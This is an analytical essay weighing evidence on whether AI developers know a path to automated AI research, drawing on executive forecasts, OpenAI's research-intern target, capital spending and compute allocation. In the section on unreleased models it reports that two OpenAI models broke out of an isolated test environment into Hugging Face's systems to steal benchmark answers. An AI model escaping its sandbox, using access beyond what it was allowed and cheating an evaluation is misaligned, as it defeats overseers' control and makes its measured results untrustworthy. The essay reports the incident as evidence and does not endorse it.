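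| Anthropic's algorithmic progress in successive half-years | The rate keeps rising | The rate levels off or falls (Naam) |
| Random assignment of research projects to teams with and without the newest model | A large advantage for AI that grows with each model | A small or constant advantage (nostalgebraist or Naam) |
| Extra AI labor for some teams and extra chips for others | Both bring better results | Only the extra chips help (a compute bottleneck) |
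| Performance in fields where the developer has little practice data | Rises soon after AI research speeds up | Rises only after wide use in those fields (Reed) |
| Share of research projects that AI completes without people | Rises steeply in 2027 | Rises slowly into the 2030s (Erdil) |

Randomly assigning teams to two groups would be the most informative test, because hiring, RL and compute would affect both groups equally, but only a developer can run it. Outsiders can track discoveries, as Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR did in August 2026 with public records from cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. But a rise in discoveries could come from more people using AI as well as from better AI. Anthropic could help without a new experiment by publishing the algorithmic progress estimates it redacted, once they are too old to be of much use to competitors.

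## What developers and outside experts have said and predicted

Much of the best evidence on AI-assisted research is confidential, and the word of people who have seen it is not a reliable substitute. Developers raise money and recruit staff by promising progress, and they would do so whether or not their methods were running out. Thane Ruthenis's *A Bear Case* (2025), a skeptical forecast posted on LessWrong, predicts that AI companies will keep seeking investment however poor their odds look, because their plans can only succeed with enormous computing power. Ruthenis adds that the companies believe their own propaganda, so even their sincere statements might not be informative.

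A prediction with a date is better evidence because it can fail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer on a known path reaches 70% of the milestones it names in advance, and a developer that is guessing reaches 20%. Reaching a milestone is then 3.5 times as likely for the developer on a known path. But if developers grade themselves and count half of their misses as successes, the chances of an announced success rise to 85% and 60%, and the ratio falls to 1.4. A target is therefore much stronger evidence if outsiders can check whether the developer met it.

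### What executives said in late 2024 and early 2025

In November 2024, as the press reported disappointing results from larger models, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that there was no wall. Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI to start Safe Superintelligence, told Reuters that gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. He said the 2010s had been the age of scaling and the field was now back in an "age of wonder and discovery". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said progress could stop at any time.

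Altman's and Sutskever's statements suited their companies. OpenAI needed investors to expect further progress, while Sutskever's company had far less money than its rivals and would benefit if ideas mattered more than scale. Amodei's warning went against Anthropic's commercial interest, so it is better evidence of what he believed. However, no outcome could have contradicted the warning.

Altman and Sutskever were also talking about different things, since Sutskever was making the L1 claim about pretraining and Altman was denying something closer to L2. Both were roughly right about the following year, when OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed and its models kept improving through RL and longer reasoning. Sutskever's claim no longer fit OpenAI in 2026, when its pretraining loss began to fall quickly.

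Altman had made a more checkable prediction in private. According to press reports, he told staff in May 2024 that he expected Orion (GPT-4.5) to be significantly better than OpenAI's previous flagship, but the finished model disappointed some employees who used it. Altman was speaking to colleagues rather than investors, so he probably meant it. If so, this is a small example of a developer sincerely believing in its methods (P2) and being wrong about what they would produce.

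By January 2025 the executives sounded more confident. Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI as it had traditionally understood the term. Amodei said he was more confident than ever that powerful capabilities were close, within two to three years. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind shortened his estimate from ten years the previous autumn to three to five. Altman gave no date or test, so nobody can check his claim. Amodei's period ends between January 2027 and January 2028, and Hassabis's between 2028 and 2030. All three had just seen the first reasoning models, so their growing confidence isn't three independent pieces of evidence.

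### The research intern

OpenAI set clearer targets on a livestream in October 2025. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026) quotes Altman as saying "we think it is plausible" that OpenAI would have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and a legitimate AI researcher by March 2028. He called these goals the "core thrust of our research program". According to The Information, Pachocki said OpenAI expected to meet the same dates, which is a stronger claim than Altman's "plausible".

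The Information also reports that automated research is one reason OpenAI has focused on coding, since models that can code can also run experiments. This is good evidence for P1, the claim that developers have a definite target, but it doesn't show that the target came before the coding tools, which OpenAI was already selling by then.

On September 6, 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* announced that the company had met the intern target, "according to our measurements". OpenAI defines an intern as a system that completes clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. The definition sets no minimum success rate and no limit on how much help the system may need.

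In the six months before the announcement, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded. OpenAI says agents need more steering as tasks become more complex, so the agents probably needed at least as much help with tasks lasting several days. High-level planning made up a tiny share of the agents' output, and people still set the research priorities.

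None of this contradicts OpenAI's claim, because human interns also need help and don't set priorities. METR's independent tests support the claim, since recent models complete some well-specified tasks that take a person about a work week. So OpenAI met its target on time by its own loose definition, and the achievement appears to be real. The likelihood ratio for this result, as evidence that known methods will reach the final target, is somewhere between the two given above.

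OpenAI's usage figures show how much its researchers rely on the agents. By mid-August, agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in the research organization. Before June, their total running time had been less than the time humans worked. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at public prices. But a team could spend that much on agents that save it little time, and OpenAI expects overall progress to grow more slowly than usage.

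The 2028 target will be harder to judge unless OpenAI defines it more precisely. OpenAI describes an automated researcher as a system that works under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment (making AI pursue what people intend). Its current agents already fit a loose reading of that description. A stricter test would require the system to choose a research question, work on it for several weeks without intervention and produce an improvement that OpenAI uses in a major training run. OpenAI could publish such a test now, before anyone knows the result.

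At least one of OpenAI's forecasts was too cautious. In *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), the company expected AI to make very small discoveries in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 80-year-old conjecture about unit distances, which most mathematicians would not call a very small discovery. A company simply exaggerating to attract investors would be unlikely to underestimate progress in this way.

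### Pachocki's account of the path

Pachocki gives the fullest account of OpenAI's view of its own direction in *An Alien Mind* (2026). He writes that the company became convinced around 2017 that progress comes from computing power, and organized its research around a few methods that could use much more of it. He sees the algorithms developed since then largely as "discoveries along the path of scaling". In mid-2023 a project called RLSlow produced the first results that made OpenAI confident it could scale up the training of reasoning models.

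That date is more than a year before the reports that Orion had disappointed, so OpenAI didn't start work on reasoning as an emergency replacement for failing pretraining. Pachocki was writing three years later, though, and people tend to remember a research program as more orderly than it was. Trouble with Orion could also have led OpenAI to put more resources into a method it had already found.

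Pachocki also supports P1. He believes OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics research by focusing on it, but the company gives priority to automated AI research and alignment because it considers them more urgent. On P2, he strongly expects, based on internal results, that the current speed of progress could continue until AI systems improve themselves. He thinks the main difficulty is keeping people involved in that process, rather than reaching that point.

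But he also calls large training runs experiments and says their results sometimes surprise OpenAI. The company expects more computing power to keep producing more intelligence, and it finds the particular methods as it goes.

Pachocki argued in November that most methods harness an intelligence that comes from pretraining. If he is right, RL and scaffolds are ways of using what a base model has already learned, and developers would build them even if pretraining were going well. If these methods only draw out existing ability, their gains should eventually shrink unless pretraining loss falls. So far the gains have been large, with o3 scoring 22 points higher than GPT-4o at almost the same loss. Pachocki could still be right, because a base model may contain a great deal of unused ability, but that possibility makes his account difficult to test.

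Others who expect automated AI research disagree about how much better pretraining has to become. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) find it plausible that existing base models are good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. This disagreement counts against the idea that the field knows one particular route, but not against P3, since a target is easier to reach if several routes lead to it.

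### Forecasts for 2027

According to overfeed.news's summary of Pachocki's post, a model with a loss of about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki writes that a similar "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027. He expects further transformative capabilities when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70.

OpenAI's best unreleased model had a loss of 0.732 in November 2026. If loss keeps falling at the 2026 rate of 0.156 a year, it will reach 0.70 in about February 2027 and 0.68 in late March. If it instead falls at the average rate from GPT-4 to that model, about 0.048 a year, it will reach 0.70 in about July 2027 and 0.68 in December 2027. At either rate, the second forecast should be testable within about 13 months.

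Pachocki's forecast will be difficult to score because he doesn't say which capabilities he expects. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, points out that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. People could therefore present anything remarkable that a model at 0.69 does as a success for the forecast. The forecast for 2027 is even weaker, since "could conceivably" allows for nothing happening. OpenAI could fix this by naming a few tasks that its current models fail and that it expects a model at 0.69 to complete.

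### Ruthenis's bear case

Ruthenis made unusually specific predictions in March 2025, expecting that no known method would be enough for AGI.

| Prediction | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 will improve on GPT-4.5 by less than GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4 | Right about pretraining, since even GPT-5.2's loss was close to GPT-4's; doubtful for overall capability |
| FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics, will probably fall by the end of 2025 | Too optimistic |
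| RL will not generalize meaningfully beyond tasks that are easy to check | Partly right; progress there is slower but hasn't stopped |
| Reports of AI innovating on its own will prove misleading or cherry-picked | Wrong in mathematics |
| GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 will bring subtle improvements and nothing paradigm-shifting | Wrong, at least in mathematics |
| Events will rule out more optimistic views by the end of 2025 | Wrong |
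| Language models will still be tools in the 2030s, without AGI or autonomous engineers ten times as productive | Not yet due |

The prediction about GPT-5 is hard to score because Ruthenis meant a model with about 100 times GPT-4's compute, but GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Ruthenis had anticipated that OpenAI might give the name to a combination of its existing products.

Ruthenis wrote that AI solving mathematics might invalidate the other predictions. AI hasn't solved mathematics, as OpenAI's model solved or made progress on only about 9% of the 4,000 problems it was given. But Ruthenis also doubted that AI would transform even fields where answers are easy to check, and AI has come much closer to transforming mathematics than Ruthenis expected.

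The essay also contains one of the clearest arguments for the limits reading. Ruthenis argued that the need for increasingly contrived scaffolds and increasingly expensive RL was strong evidence that language models have no real autonomy. If they had any, Ruthenis reasoned, even a simple set-up like AutoGPT, a 2023 program that called a language model in a loop, would have revealed it.

Ruthenis was right that the models of 2023 couldn't do much in a simple loop, but mistook this for a permanent property of language models. By 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 could fix 82% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified using mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold nearly that simple. Code repair is a favorable case, however, and Naam's figures from OpenAI and Google suggest that models still need frequent help with ordinary work.

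### Marcus and the Stanford panel

Marcus wrote in March 2022 that deep learning was hitting a wall, and argued in April 2024 that language models had reached diminishing returns. The 2022 claim was wrong as a forecast of overall progress, because GPT-4 and the reasoning models came later. The 2024 claim was more accurate about OpenAI's pretraining, which barely advanced for more than a year and a half afterward, but overall progress sped up during that period. Marcus was as vague about what "wall" means as Altman was in denying there is one, and Marcus also has a reputation at stake.

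The most authoritative recent support for the view that developers are reaching capability limits comes from Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years. In *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, Constantin (2026) reports on the edition published on November 10, 2026. Michael Wooldridge of Oxford chaired the 12-person panel, whose members include Peter Norvig and Sara Hooker. The panel credits scaling with the main advances of the past five years, but says developers are running short of good new data and the computing power behind frontier models has become too expensive.

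The panel thinks future progress will come from better algorithms, longer reasoning and smaller models. This is L1 plus an account of how progress will continue, so it doesn't support L2. It also describes much of what developers had been doing since 2024. Anthropic's modest training runs fit the panel's expectations well. However, the panel's warning about data fits poorly with the losses OpenAI published 12 days later. A data shortage could still come, but it hadn't stopped pretraining from improving in 2026.

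The panel warned that its report would be out of date by the time anyone read it. A study that 12 people write every five years can't easily keep up with a trend that changed in February. The panel also concluded that AI "is not yet paying its way", because its effects don't show up in macroeconomic data or companies' returns. That conclusion is about profits and adoption, and it could be true even if the technology is improving quickly.

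### Dwarkesh Patel's change of mind

By contrast, Dwarkesh Patel shortened his forecast three days after the AI100 report. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason for the change was AI's rapid progress in mathematics, along with the evidence on AI-assisted research.

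Patel had argued publicly for the slower view, so changing his mind did some harm to his reputation. That makes his sincerity more credible, but it adds little evidence about the technology. He was reacting to mathematical results and research data that everyone else could see, and a reader who has already taken those into account shouldn't count them again because he changed his mind.

His argument depends on whether AI research resembles mathematics. It does in that results can be checked, since a new training method either lowers the loss or doesn't. But checking a proof takes little computing power, while checking a training method can require a large experiment, and the benefits of some methods may appear only at full scale. Pachocki's remark that OpenAI didn't prioritize mathematics research supports Patel's case. If the mathematical results came mostly from general improvements rather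 than special training, similar gains in other technical fields are more likely.

Patel's forecasts have dates, unlike Altman's January 2025 statement. Patel's first forecast will be wrong if AI can't match the best AI researchers by the end of 2028.

### If scaling stopped, could developers find something else?

The blogger Scott Alexander has argued that developers might not be stuck for long even if their current methods stopped working. In his view, they concentrate on scaling because it works. If scaling stopped working, they could all move their researchers and computing power to searching for a new paradigm, and they would probably find one if it exists.

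Alexander's argument is about developers' ability to find unknown methods, whereas P2 is the claim that developers believe *known* methods will reach the target. Developers could have a reasonable chance of finding new methods without knowing a path, since they can't say what those methods are or when they will work. The argument does make the limits reading less important, because even if L2 were true of today's methods, the resulting slowdown might be short.

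OpenAI's turn to reasoning models shows that a developer can find a major new method, but it differs somewhat from the case Alexander describes. According to Pachocki, OpenAI had promising results in mid-2023, when it was as committed to scaling as ever, and it still needed more than a year to release o1. A search that began only after progress had stalled could take much longer. Developers may also have less spare research effort than the argument assumes, because competition already gives them reason to pursue every promising idea. In late 2024, Sutskever said that everyone was looking for the next thing.

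Some missing abilities may also need a fundamentally different design. The researcher Steven Byrnes doubts that developers can turn today's language models into systems that truly keep learning after training. If that ability is necessary, moving people from scaling to research would help, but nobody knows how many attempts would fail first.

Ruthenis agrees with Alexander that somebody will probably find a new approach. Ruthenis thinks only a few major insights are missing but guesses that finding them will take 5 to 15 years, so the two disagree mostly about how long the search would take. The main capability indexes were still rising in late 2026, so developers haven't yet needed a new approach.

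## What developers spend on and what they hold back

A company that acts on a forecast loses money if the forecast is wrong, so its spending is usually better evidence of its beliefs than its statements are. Those beliefs can still be mistaken, so spending is mainly evidence for P2 (developers believe known methods will reach their target) and only indirectly for P3 (those methods will reach it).

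### Three trillion dollars of commitments

By late October 2026, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle had committed to more than $3 trillion of future spending. 凤凰网's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026), which relays a count by Bloomberg, divides this into $1.3 trillion of leases and $1.9 trillion of other purchases. Alphabet had committed to more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier. Meta had committed to more than $800 billion, almost half of it for data center leases that hadn't started yet and run for up to 30 years. The count includes some unrelated items, such as content licenses, and leaves out existing leases and debt.

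The plans for 2026 alone are easier to compare. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, lists planned spending of $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. That adds up to as much as $740 billion, 80% more than the roughly $410 billion the four spent in 2025. In the third quarter, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta each spent more on capital investment than their operations brought in.

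Demand for existing models could justify much of what AI companies spend, so high spending doesn't by itself show that they expect AI to keep improving. PYMNTS's *Tech Giants' $724 Billion AI Bill Sparks Investor Worry* (2026) reported that Alphabet's cloud revenue had grown by 82%, and Axios' *AI's $1 trillion risk keeps growing* (2026) reported in May that computing power was scarce and demand was at a record. A company with customers waiting would build data centers even if it expected no better model. Some of the demand may be weaker than it looks, because Axios' *The AI boom isn't going anywhere* (2025) noted signs that AI companies were financing one another's purchases.

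Much of the money also comes from companies that don't need to lead at the frontier. Amazon and Microsoft account for more than half of the $740 billion. Siegler (2026) reports in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that both companies' chief executives have said publicly that they are comfortable with others leading. Both companies have invested in OpenAI and Anthropic, and both still work on their own models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. By its estimates for the other large labs, the top five together used roughly a third to a half.

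Fear of falling behind can keep a company spending even if it has doubts. "We're in a game of leapfrog now," an analyst named Thill told Fortune (2026). *Big Tech Is Spending More Than Ever on AI* (2025) quotes Mark Zuckerberg giving a related reason for Meta to build early. He said that doing so prepares the company for the most optimistic case, and that in the worst case it can build more slowly for a while and grow into what it has.

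A company could think AI will probably stall and still build a data center. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the data center costs $10 billion. It will be worth $60 billion if AI keeps improving as hoped, and $7 billion if AI stalls and the chips can only serve today's models. Building it is profitable on average if the chance of the good outcome is above about 6%. The company would need better odds if a failed bet would endanger the whole business, which is a growing concern as more of the money is borrowed.

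Altman and Zuckerberg have committed huge sums while saying that the industry has created an investment bubble, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported. The reverse inference, from a collapse in spending to L2, is just as weak. Krugman, in *When the Chips Are Down*, points out that the spending makes sense only if AI brings large economic gains and the companies that move first keep a large share of them. Cheaper Chinese models could take that share away, and investors could then lose a great deal of money even if the technology was improving as fast as anyone had hoped.

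### How developers divide their compute

How a developer uses its chips is more informative than how many it has. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. By Epoch AI's published estimates, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and training in 2024 and $1.8 billion on serving users. In 2025 the split was roughly even.

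OpenAI's spending on research compute grew by about two thirds even as its share of the compute budget fell. The company's planned $50 billion for 2026 is about triple its 2025 compute budget, which implies a 2025 budget of around $17 billion. Research's half of that is more than $8 billion. The falling share doesn't by itself show that OpenAI has run out of research ideas and is turning to sales.

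Within research, the training runs that produce released models are a small item. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared OpenAI with two Chinese developers that had disclosed their costs before listing on the stock exchange:

| Developer | Period of spending | Research and training compute | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
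| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went to experiments, artificial training data, basic research and models that nobody outside the company used. The final runs would probably make up a larger share of the calculations than of the spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

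These figures fit a loose version of the known-path reading better than a strict one. If OpenAI knew exactly which methods would work, it could spend most of its money applying them. Denain and Wu think a leading developer has to pay for exploration because it faces many plausible directions, while a follower can copy what worked. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea, but Z.ai's share doesn't. A company whose old methods were failing would probably also spend heavily on experiments, so the split alone does little to show which reading is right.

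A change in how developers split compute between customers and research would be more informative. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, which assumes that AI takes over AI research, projects that the leading company in 2027 will use 35% of its compute for large experiments, 20% for generating training data and 5% to 10% for running its AI researchers. Customers would get a smaller share than OpenAI gave them in 2025. A developer that turns away paying customers to free up chips for automated research gives up certain revenue for an uncertain gain, which is stronger evidence that it believes in that research than buying more chips for both. Meta has done something like this on a small scale. Zuckerberg said in October 2025 that its advertising business was running in a "compute-starved state" while AI research got more resources.

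### Why the models of 2025 were often smaller

The same scarcity helps to explain why OpenAI followed GPT-4.5 with a model that took less compute to train. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025, according to Transformer. Another hundredfold increase in training compute, in line with the old pattern, would have taken at least 200,000 of them, and probably more, for about three months. By one estimate, users' requests occupied 44% of the chips, which would have left 280,000 for everything else. Josh You said that tying up so many for a single run "would be pretty irresponsible".

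The old pattern also required compute to grow faster than the supply of chips allowed. If compute grows fourfold a year and the largest run always gets the same share of it, a hundredfold increase takes about three years and four months. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so a model with 100 times its compute wasn't due until the middle of 2026, and You expected the first new run of about that size in 2027.

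Scarcity is only part of the explanation. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that it has since fixed its problems with pretraining. So OpenAI was having trouble with its large runs, and it also had a cheaper alternative to them. Neither is a limit of the method, but outsiders who saw one small model after another in 2025 couldn't have known that.

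### Patel's argument about RL environments

Dwarkesh Patel's inference from developers' purchases of RL environments, in the December 2025 Dwarkesh Podcast essay, is easier to assess one step at a time:

1. Developers pay a whole supply chain of companies to build RL environments that teach models particular skills.
2. AI that learned on the job, as people do, would pick up such skills without this training.
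3. If developers expected such AI soon, the training would be a waste of money.
4. Developers understand their own prospects and don't knowingly waste money.
5. So AI that learns on the job isn't near.
6. AGI has to learn on the job, so AGI isn't near either.

The third step is the weakest, because it depends on how quickly the training pays for itself. Suppose a set of environments costs $1 million and teaches a skill that brings in $200,000 a month. The developer recovers its money in five months. Even if it expects AI that learns on the job to arrive in two years and make the skill worthless, it can still expect a profit of $3.8 million. Buying the environments therefore shows only that the developer doesn't expect such AI within about five months.

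The second step assumes that the environments are an alternative to general learning, but they may be a way to achieve it if practicing thousands of different tasks makes a model better at working out new ones. Whether that happens is an empirical question, and Patel's observation that developers keep buying more environments fits either answer.

It is also unclear whether progress needs learning on the job as much as the last step implies. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, a response to an earlier essay, Zvi Mowshowitz calls the extent of that need a key question and is less skeptical than Patel was about the pace of progress. The step is even weaker for the narrower target of AI that does AI research, because a developer can train a model on research tasks in advance, and that model could then help find a method for learning on the job.

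The spending supports only a modest conclusion about P2. In late 2025, developers weren't confident enough of an early breakthrough in on-the-job learning to stop paying for the alternative. This doesn't show that they thought their methods were reaching their limits.

### Models the public can't use

Outsiders often cannot test developers' best models. One such model came to light in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal benchmark answers. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that one of the two was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, and that it was more capable than the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's loss figures suggest that its internal models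 were two or three months ahead of its public ones in the second half of 2026.

A constant delay between developing a model and releasing it has little effect on the evidence on trends. If every model is released three months late, the curve of released models shifts three months to the right but keeps its slope. A changing delay is a bigger problem because it also changes the slope.

Suppose a developer's internal models improve by 15 index points a year, and the delay before it releases them grows from two months to five over one quarter. Its released models will not improve in that quarter. If the delay then shrinks to two months over the next quarter, the public will see six months of progress in three, an apparent rate of 30 points a year. Observers could report a plateau and then a sudden acceleration, even though the internal models improved at the same rate throughout.

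### The lull of August 2026

Something like the first half of this happened in the summer of 2026. On August 19, Siegler wrote that AI development seemed to be "sort of paused", at least at the frontier. The US government had already suspended Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks and forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. The White House was planning to vet frontier models before wide release, and employees of the leading labs were calling for a way to slow development down.

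After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped RL training on its upcoming models for two weeks and put its largest planned RL run on hold, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). On August 7, it told Axios that it couldn't rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its next model, Astra, and would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

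Siegler listed less flattering explanations too. The labs might be trying to keep competitors out or to control their spending before going public, or they might have run out of computing power. Someone who followed only the releases could have offered another explanation, that the models had stopped improving.

If a developer has only delayed its next model, that model should be clearly better than the last one, since the research behind it continued or had already succeeded, whereas a model from a developer that has reached a limit should disappoint despite the wait. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, reported that the company had restarted the large RL run on August 28 and would release Astra soon. Astra had scored 100% on a test of exploiting known software flaws. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI also tested it on 20 newer ones,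 where it succeeded far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol while writing much less text.

These are OpenAI's own results in one field with checkable answers. But METR found that recent models, including Astra, can complete some tasks that take about a work week, which one wouldn't expect if OpenAI had used August to hide a failure. The intrusion that triggered the pause was also real. Hugging Face detected it and reported it to the police before OpenAI made the connection.

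Safeguards can slow a developer even after a pause ends. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used for the inference being monitored. If that overhead applied to all of a developer's compute, the same chips would do about 17% less useful work. With compute growing fourfold a year, this would be a one-time delay of about seven weeks. An outsider who compared total compute with results would see slightly lower returns and might blame the training methods.

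### Calls to slow down

On June 4, Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from the option to slow or pause frontier development. In late July, more than 1,200 employees of leading labs, including Amodei and Pachocki, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a slowdown, but did not yet ask any company to slow down. In September, Amodei went further and called the "exponential" growth of AI a "warning sign that we need to slow down" (CBS News, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI*, 2026). Altman and Elon Musk supported him (Free Press Journal, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Urges AI Industry To Slow Down*, 2026).

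On its face this is evidence that Amodei expects fast progress, because there would be no need to slow progress that was about to stop by itself. Critics have other explanations. One is "doom marketing", in which a company advertises its product by describing it as dangerously powerful. Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) notes that the June post came days after Anthropic had filed confidentially to go public. Another is regulatory capture, in which established companies shape rules to keep competitors out. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* makes this charge about Amodei's proposal to let the government block models that fail independent safety tests. The article expects the proposal to hurt developers of open models most.

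The charge of regulatory capture would be stronger if the limits reading were true. When the leaders stop improving, followers catch up, and a rule that keeps followers out becomes more valuable to the leaders. So a developer that privately believed L2 would also have a motive to ask for strict rules and to justify them by talking of rapid progress.

The details of a proposal help show the motive behind it. A rule that makes it expensive to enter the market protects the leaders, whereas a cap on the most advanced training runs holds them back and lets followers catch up. Fortune (2026) reports that Amodei told critics Anthropic tries hard to make proposals that "disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies". A slowdown that applies only to frontier companies fits that description, but mandatory testing fits it less well if small developers have to pay for the same tests.

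Critics also ask why the labs don't just stop. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) finds some merit in this objection, and Anthropic has been securing more compute, partly to meet demand. But a company can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to do so alone, because its rivals would overtake it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the labs' position this way. Felstead (2026) also warns that antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, could prevent a joint pause. The labs' continued racing therefore doesn't show that their warnings are insincere.

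The July statement is harder to attribute to one company's marketing because its signers work for rival companies. Many of them also see unreleased models and internal results. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, compared the coming "intelligence explosion" to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction". This evidence makes it likely that many of the people closest to the work believe P2, though they read one another's arguments and many have a financial interest in their employer's success.

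OpenAI's two-week pause is better evidence than any of these statements because the company lost research time while its competitors were free to continue. But the pause is mostly evidence of concern about the models OpenAI already had. A developer could be alarmed by a model's ability to break into computers without knowing whether the next model will be able to do AI research.
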